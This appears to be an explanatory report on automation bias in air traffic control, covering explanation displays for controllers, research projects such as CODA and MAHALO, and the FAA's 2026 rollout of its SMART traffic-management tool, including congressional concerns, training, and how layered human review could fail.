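Reading even a good explanation takes some of the controller's attention away from the traffic. Before the thunderstorms built up, the controller in the earlier example had five spare seconds in each minute. At four words a second, reading a 20-word explanation would take all five, leaving no time to compare it with the radar display. Once the storms arrived, the controller had more work than time, so reading the explanation would mean delaying a pilot or looking less at other aircraft. It could therefore help the controller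 avoid a commission error but make an omission error more likely.

Cocchioni and colleagues found that in urgent situations, controllers generally prefer any workable solution and may not want to spend effort understanding it. They suggest that showing the intended distance between the aircraft would then be enough, and that controllers should be able to choose what else they see and when. This fits EASA's view that the amount of explanation should suit the situation.

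A single distance is quick to read, but the tool calculates it from the same data as the advice. In the earlier example of a commission error, the resolution tool lacked a third aircraft's clearance, so it would have shown a comfortable distance between the first two aircraft. A longer explanation would also have left out the conflict with the third, and the controller could have understood the reasoning and still accepted bad advice. A short reminder that the tool uses only clearances already entered would have been more useful.

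Pictures may be quicker to take in than text. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays of computer-generated solutions on 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. One display showed only the proposed solution. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the software had explored. Green marked where an aircraft could safely fly, and red marked where it would come within 7 miles of another.

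The heat map lowered mental workload, as measured from electrical activity in the brain, and made participants more willing to use the tool. But neither result shows that people were better at judging the solutions. Workload could have fallen because the heat map made checking easier, or because participants checked less.

In interviews, the experts preferred the display without the heat map. They worried about losing time and thought the colours could clutter the screen and hide critical information. The students generally liked the heat map. Its effect on willingness to use the tool did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference. For an urgent conflict, the experts' objection deserves some weight, because they know what else a controller has to watch.

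Participants considered the heat map more valuable for training and planning than for live control. Pham and colleagues similarly argue that in urgent work, explanations mainly improve people's understanding for later situations. After a shift, a controller could study why the tool proposed a bad turn, and recognise the same problem more quickly next time. The explanation would then be part of training again, though with an example from the controller's own traffic.

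Researchers on CODA, a newer European project, are trying to fit explanations into live work by keeping them short. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for non-critical tasks that leaves separation and conflict resolution to the controller. The display shows whether the controller or the assistant is responsible for a task, and gives a brief reason for each suggestion. The researchers held workshops with expert controllers to work out when the assistant should explain itself and which tasks it may take on.

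CODA's assistant has three modes. In the first it only informs the controller, in the second it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in the third it starts an action that the controller can veto. The software chooses the mode partly from the amount of traffic and the controller's estimated condition. If heavy traffic triggers the third mode, the assistant has the same weakness as the tower assistant whose changes take effect unless the controller objects. Restricting the assistant to non-critical tasks limits the harm, but designers should be wary of using the same arrangement to separate aircraft.

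### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change the order of the work, so that controllers choose a solution before the tool shows its own. The CORDIS summary gives a reason to do this, though it does not propose it. Without an advisory system, controllers search the traffic for information before deciding, whereas an advisory immediately gives them a solution to judge. Requiring controllers to decide first would preserve that search for information.

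In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite, that a tool should give its advice before the operator has decided how to act. This makes sense if the purpose is to save work, because a controller who has already found a good solution has little need for another. But a solution the controller finds first is valuable for catching the tool's errors, because the tool did not influence it.

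MAHALO had no condition in which controllers decided first, so it did not measure how long this would take, and its response times give only a hint. In one Swedish scenario, controllers responded significantly faster to personal advice than to the group's advice. In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers disguised 16 controllers' own past solutions as computer advice, and the controllers responded to these faster than to other solutions. Controllers seem to take longer to deal with advice that differs from their own plan, and a controller who has already made a plan will notice more of these differences.

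A controller might need 10 seconds to look at a proposal and accept it, but 30 seconds to work out a solution and then compare it with the tool's. Deciding first would then add 20 seconds per conflict, or less than seven minutes over a shift with 20 conflicts. The controller may have time for that, but if six of the conflicts came within ten busy minutes, deciding first would take two extra minutes out of those ten.

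A centre could instead hide the advice at first for one conflict in ten, chosen at random when traffic is light. This would take about 40 seconds per shift and give controllers some practice working without the tool. It would catch few of the tool's errors, but the centre could record the controller's solution before and after the advice appears to learn whether people change bad solutions to good ones or good ones to bad. The latter is possible, since participants in interviews by Cartocci and colleagues reported that a differing proposal sometimes made controllers, especially students, doubt their own solution.

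The same idea could help with conflicts that a probe misses. A controller taking over a sector could search the radar display before looking at the alert list. A full search would take only 15 seconds and would reveal any conflict missing from the list. If the probe misses one conflict in 1,000, the search would rarely find a missed conflict, so its main benefit would probably be to keep controllers in the habit of looking.

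## The FAA's SMART tool in 2026

Since 10 November 2026, the FAA has used an AI tool called SMART to advise on traffic at all 22 US en route centres. Officials answer most questions about its safety by pointing out that people decide whether to follow the advice. That safeguard works only if those people can tell good advice from bad. A sector controller may have only seconds to judge a tool's advice, while traffic managers, who plan routes and departure times, usually have longer.

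### What SMART does and doesn't do

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and controller staffing, to predict which airports and parts of the airspace will have more aircraft than they can handle. FAA specialists use its output to recommend other routes or times. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, describes SMART as an enhancement within a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will supply the data and become the core technology of the FAA's national Command Center.

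At a Senate hearing in May, someone asked FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford about airlines that bunch their flights in the ten minutes before and after the hour. Bedford called current traffic management "chaotic" and brought up SMART, according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Bunching can cause delays even if nothing goes wrong. For example, if an airport can handle 40 departures an hour and airlines schedule all 40 within 20 minutes, the last flight will leave 40 minutes late and the average delay will be about 20 minutes. Planners can avoid the queue by spreading the flights over the hour in advance.

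SMART is also supposed to help with storms. The FAA now blocks off bad weather in large rectangles, according to a government fact sheet quoted in *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Storms have irregular shapes, with narrow gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. A clearer picture of the weather would let planners use more of that airspace.

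SMART does not separate aircraft, but the FAA's wording could confuse people about this. The agency says that SMART will identify "potential conflicts before they occur". To a controller, a conflict is a predicted loss of separation, so one who took the phrase literally might think that SMART had already looked for converging aircraft. In the same announcement, Bedford spoke more precisely of "scheduling conflicts", in which too many flights need the same runway or airspace at the same time.

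### The path of a recommendation

FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). The Command Center passes the recommendations to air traffic facilities, whose managers decide whether to implement them. Controllers then handle the resulting traffic and remain responsible for separating aircraft.

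Three groups of people therefore handle each recommendation before it takes effect. The specialists analyse the data and local managers can reject the recommendation, so both groups judge it. It is unclear whether the Command Center does too. Ortutay and Funk write that it "relays" the recommendations, which could mean that its staff check each one against the national picture or simply forward it.

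Accounts also differ on who can refuse SMART's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes The New York Times as writing that controllers can "choose to heed or ignore" them. If local management decides whether to accept a recommendation, a controller may first see it as a plan that management has already approved. The controller can still turn an aircraft to keep it safe, but it is less clear whether they can reject the plan.

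### From contract to nationwide use in 20 weeks

The FAA awarded a startup, Air Space Intelligence, a 12-year, $875 million contract on 22 June 2026 that covers both SMART and the larger data system. SMART began limited operations on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. The FAA extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November.

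Thirteen weeks is very short for developing new air traffic software, but the company already had Flyways, a product that suggests routes to airline dispatchers. Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021. "It doesn't decide the route," Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). The airline credits Flyways with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year.

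Five years of airline use is good evidence that the company can calculate efficient routes, but weaker evidence that it can solve the FAA's problem. A dispatcher plans for one airline, while the FAA has to fit every airline's flights into the same airspace. For example, a gap between two storms may be the best route for each of 30 flights considered separately, but have room for only ten.

The FAA says that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, or fewer than four a day. They saved an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each, for a total of about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons. The largest saving that Ortutay and Funk report was 42 minutes, on a flight from Tampa to Dallas.

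These results are encouraging for a new tool but hard to interpret. The agency presented them as coming from the test in the Washington area, but a flight from Tampa to Dallas does not pass near Washington. It is also unclear what the 10 minutes are measured against. A traffic manager without SMART might have found a shorter route too, perhaps a little later.

The figures are even less informative about overreliance because they leave out how many recommendations people received, how many they declined and how many turned out to be bad. If managers accepted 180 out of 180, they may have had an excellent tool or they may not have been checking, whereas accepting 180 out of 400 would show that they were choosing, though perhaps not well. The FAA could find out by comparing the accepted and declined recommendations with the weather and traffic that followed.

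Even if all 180 reroutes went well, the tool could still give bad advice as often as about 1 time in 60, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing 180 good reroutes in a row. If nationwide use led to 20 times as many reroutes, or 72 a day, more than one a day could be bad. Most bad reroutes would only waste fuel or cause delay, but some would send too many aircraft into a sector.

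### Day 50 of a 90-day evaluation

Members of Congress understood that the Washington launch would begin with a 90-day evaluation before any nationwide deployment. Counted from 21 September, that evaluation would end on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50.

There is a case for expanding SMART early, because it only makes recommendations and, if they are good, delay means more time in the air. At 72 reroutes a day, each saving 10 minutes, waiting another 40 days would have added about 480 hours of flying time. The FAA may also have continued the evaluation after the expansion.

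But the expansion made the evaluation less useful. While only Washington had SMART, the FAA could compare delays and overloaded sectors there with those at centres without it. Once every centre has the tool, the FAA can no longer make that comparison. It could have kept a comparison group for longer by adding two centres a week in random order, which would have taken about 11 weeks. During that time, it could have compared the centres that had started with those still waiting.

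A trial from late September to early November also includes little of the summer thunderstorm season, when rerouting is hardest, and little winter weather. Even the full 90 days would have missed the summer. A statement of limits based on this trial should therefore say that nobody has yet tested the tool in operation through a summer.

### What the FAA has said about the tool's limits

Officials have consistently described SMART as an aid to human decisions. "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, according to the department, SMART gives recommendations to FAA personnel, who keep the authority to decide whether to implement them. SMART does not control aircraft or replace controllers.

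These statements make it fairly clear who is responsible, but they would not help a traffic manager pick out a doubtful recommendation. Of the six things a good statement of limits should cover, the FAA has publicly explained the tool's intended role and, less clearly, who decides. It has listed many of the tool's inputs, but not the information the tool lacks. In its launch announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the FAA promises recommendations that "will improve how the airspace is managed", which does not indicate that some may make things worse.

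The FAA writes its press releases for the public and may have told its specialists much more. If so, it would answer many of its critics by publishing that material.

Narrow gaps between storms are an obvious subject for a specific warning. Suppose SMART finds a gap 60 miles wide, which an aircraft will reach in 90 minutes. The forecast is for the gap to narrow by 10 miles an hour, so it should still be 45 miles wide when the aircraft arrives. If it narrows by 20 miles an hour instead, it will be 30 miles wide, and some pilots will ask to fly around the storms. A controller with a dozen flights on that route could get a dozen such requests within a few minutes.

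The old rectangles waste airspace, but they also leave a margin for bad forecasts. Planners who replace them with narrow corridors give up some of that margin and need to know when the loss matters. A useful instruction might be: "If a route passes through a gap less than 50 miles wide, recheck the current weather 30 minutes before the first aircraft gets there." These numbers are invented, and the FAA would have to determine the real ones through testing.

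That line also calls for a check after the recommendation has been approved, because a route that a manager was right to accept at noon can be a bad one by 1:30.

### The dispute over training

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART, according to *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026). By contrast, the head of the airlines' trade association said in the FAA's June announcement that the airlines were coordinating closely with the agency.

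A union has its own reasons to want a part in such decisions, including bargaining over working conditions. But controllers also know things the developer needs, such as which routes look open on a map but cause trouble in practice. IFATCA complains that developers often involve controllers too late, while the American union says the FAA did not involve it at all.

FAA leaders tried to reassure critics in person. In *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, Graham (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a "good conversation" with Bedford had eased some worries. But a week later, Beyer joined a call for a pause.

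That call came in a letter of 9 October from more than two dozen members of Congress, led by April McClain Delaney of Maryland. They wrote that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch "mere days in advance or not at all". They also said they had seen no safety evaluations and knew of no efforts to train staff, according to the copy from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). Citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, they raised the risk of automation bias and argued that overworked people are especially prone to it.

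Several of their questions are worth asking about any decision-support tool. They asked what training staff had received, how much weight managers and controllers should give to SMART's recommendations compared with other factors, and how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local management has accepted it, and whether anyone records these overrides.

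A manager should give SMART a lot of weight when the forecast is stable and the data are current, and much less when storms are developing faster than predicted. A fixed weight would be wrong in most situations, and an instruction to "use your judgement" would not tell managers how much weight to give it. The FAA would have to explain how to recognise each situation. Explanations of this kind helped busy novices in the experiment by Woroch and colleagues, but as of 2019 the FAA's training materials did not commonly include them.

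On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They wrote that frontline staff had "received limited training and information", and worried that the AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to language models making things up. That would be an odd failure for software that only forecasts traffic. An outdated staffing figure or a bad weather forecast may be more likely to cause its errors. But on 9 October, lawmakers had also asked which AI models SMART uses. Without that information, outsiders can only guess which failures to worry about.

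The FAA announced the nationwide expansion four weeks later without addressing the questions about testing and training, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it (Ryan, 2026). They asked which data the agency had used for validation and how air traffic control would keep working if the software failed, and they wanted a reply by 30 November.

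They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, staff may be afraid to report it when SMART gives bad advice. The people who use the tool every day will be the first to see such failures, and the FAA cannot warn others about them if those people stay silent.

Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. Lawmakers called the tool "untested", but they knew only that they had not seen the tests. The FAA has repeatedly answered that people make the decisions, which is a reason to train those people well but doesn't show that anyone has.

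Training needs also depend on a person's role. The Washington specialists need the most training because they work with the software directly. Local managers need to know when to doubt a recommendation. A sector controller who never sees SMART's output can't rely on it in the ordinary sense and may need only a short briefing, mainly to explain that SMART has not checked the separation between aircraft. Complaints that "frontline" staff received little training could therefore describe a serious failure or a fairly small one, depending on those staff's roles.

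### What M-25-21 asks for

The White House Office of Management and Budget's rules for AI in federal agencies, set out in Memorandum M-25-21, may already require the training. According to the lawmakers' 9 October summary, the memorandum classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and give operators sufficient training.

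The American duty to train falls on the agency that runs the air traffic service. It therefore affects controllers more directly than the EU's AI Act, whose provision on trained overseers may never apply to air traffic control.

The lawmakers asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact. If so, they wanted proof that it had followed the required practices. If it had decided SMART was not high-impact, or had waived any of the practices, they wanted the written determination.

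SMART seems to fall within the category, because the FAA itself has called it an air traffic control management tool and managers use its advice to decide where aircraft will fly. The FAA could argue that SMART controls nothing, since it advises planners and has no connection to the systems that controllers use to direct aircraft. But if an agency could avoid the duty to train operators by pointing out that operators make the decisions, the duty would disappear in the cases where it is most useful.

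"Sufficient" training could also mean different things. It might be an hour of slides on how to open the weather display, or a day in a simulator that includes several bad recommendations. The experiments on failure training suggest that only the simulator training would do much to make people check the recommendations.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Radar data and communications with aircraft had become unreliable while more than 3,500 were in the air, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). By 7:05 that evening, at least 827 flights had diverted.

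The timing made people suspect SMART, but officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network. Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART could have contributed, because it is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the traffic near airports and en route. The developer also denied that its products or their integration with the FAA's systems had played any part. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

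The FAA and the developer both had an interest in clearing SMART of blame, and investigators were still looking for the underlying cause that night. But their explanation is plausible, because a planning tool that sends nothing directly to the radar and radio systems has no obvious way to overload them.

The lack of a connection doesn't protect against bad advice from SMART, because people approve its recommended routes and pass them on to aircraft.

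### Where people could rely on SMART too much

A bad recommendation has to get past the Washington specialists, the Command Center and local management, but each group has a reason to check less carefully. The specialists know that a facility can decline. Local managers know that experts have already looked at the recommendation. It reaches them from the Command Center, which gives it more authority than a suggestion on a screen would have, and they may not think of it as computer advice.

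Suppose 100 recommendations are bad and a careful person would catch 60% of them. The table shows how many get through if the groups check with different amounts of care. A person who assumes others are checking catches 30% in the first group and 15% in the later groups.

| Who checks | Bad recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| One careful person, working alone | 40 |
| Three careful groups, working independently | 6 |
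| Careful specialists, then two groups that rely on them | 29 |
| Three groups that all rely on each other | 51 |

In the last case, three groups do worse than one careful person. The percentages are invented, but there is some reason to worry. In crew experiments by Skitka and colleagues, two people with the same aid caught no more of its errors than one person did.

A better arrangement would give each group something different to check, so that each would know no other group was doing its part. The specialists could confirm that the data are current. The Command Center could check that a reroute does not just move the congestion to another region, and local managers could compare the plan with the current local weather and the number of controllers on duty.

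Extra time helps, but the amount varies. The FAA says it can deal with some problems weeks or months ahead, leaving plenty of time for a second opinion, but a reroute around a growing storm may have to go out within minutes. The specialists will also have the most recommendations to review on stormy days, when the advice is probably least reliable. A review process that works for four reroutes a day may not work for 70.

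The FAA could measure overreliance on SMART by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad planning recommendation and seeing who catches it. Because many recommendations take effect hours later, the agency could withdraw the bad one long before it affected any aircraft. The same test would be unsafe for a controller who has two minutes to separate two airliners. The FAA would need a very dependable way to withdraw the false recommendations, and should probably start in a simulator.

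People can also rely on SMART when it recommends nothing. If it predicts no congestion over Ohio, managers may stop looking at Ohio, just as controllers may stop looking for problems when an alert list is empty. If the prediction is wrong, none of the three groups would catch the error, because they would have no recommendation to review.

SMART's main selling point, that it would put everything on one platform, could make such omissions more likely. The FAA complains that staff now need numerous screens and spreadsheets to find the information they use. A single platform will save time and prevent some mistakes, but separate sources let people notice when one of them is wrong, and British controllers compare the output of different tools for this reason. If SMART receives an outdated staffing figure and also displays it, a manager who checks the recommendation against the display will find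 that they agree. The FAA could keep a few of the most important sources, such as weather radar and the facility's own roster, available outside the platform.

A planning error would affect sector controllers even if they had never heard of SMART. The FAA expects the new software to increase airspace capacity. Suppose a sector can safely take 18 aircraft, and managers who distrust their forecasts plan for 15. If a storm pushes three extra aircraft into the sector, the controller has 18 and can cope. If managers trust SMART enough to plan for 18, the same storm leaves the controller with 21. The controller would be responsible for separating all of them, with less time for each.
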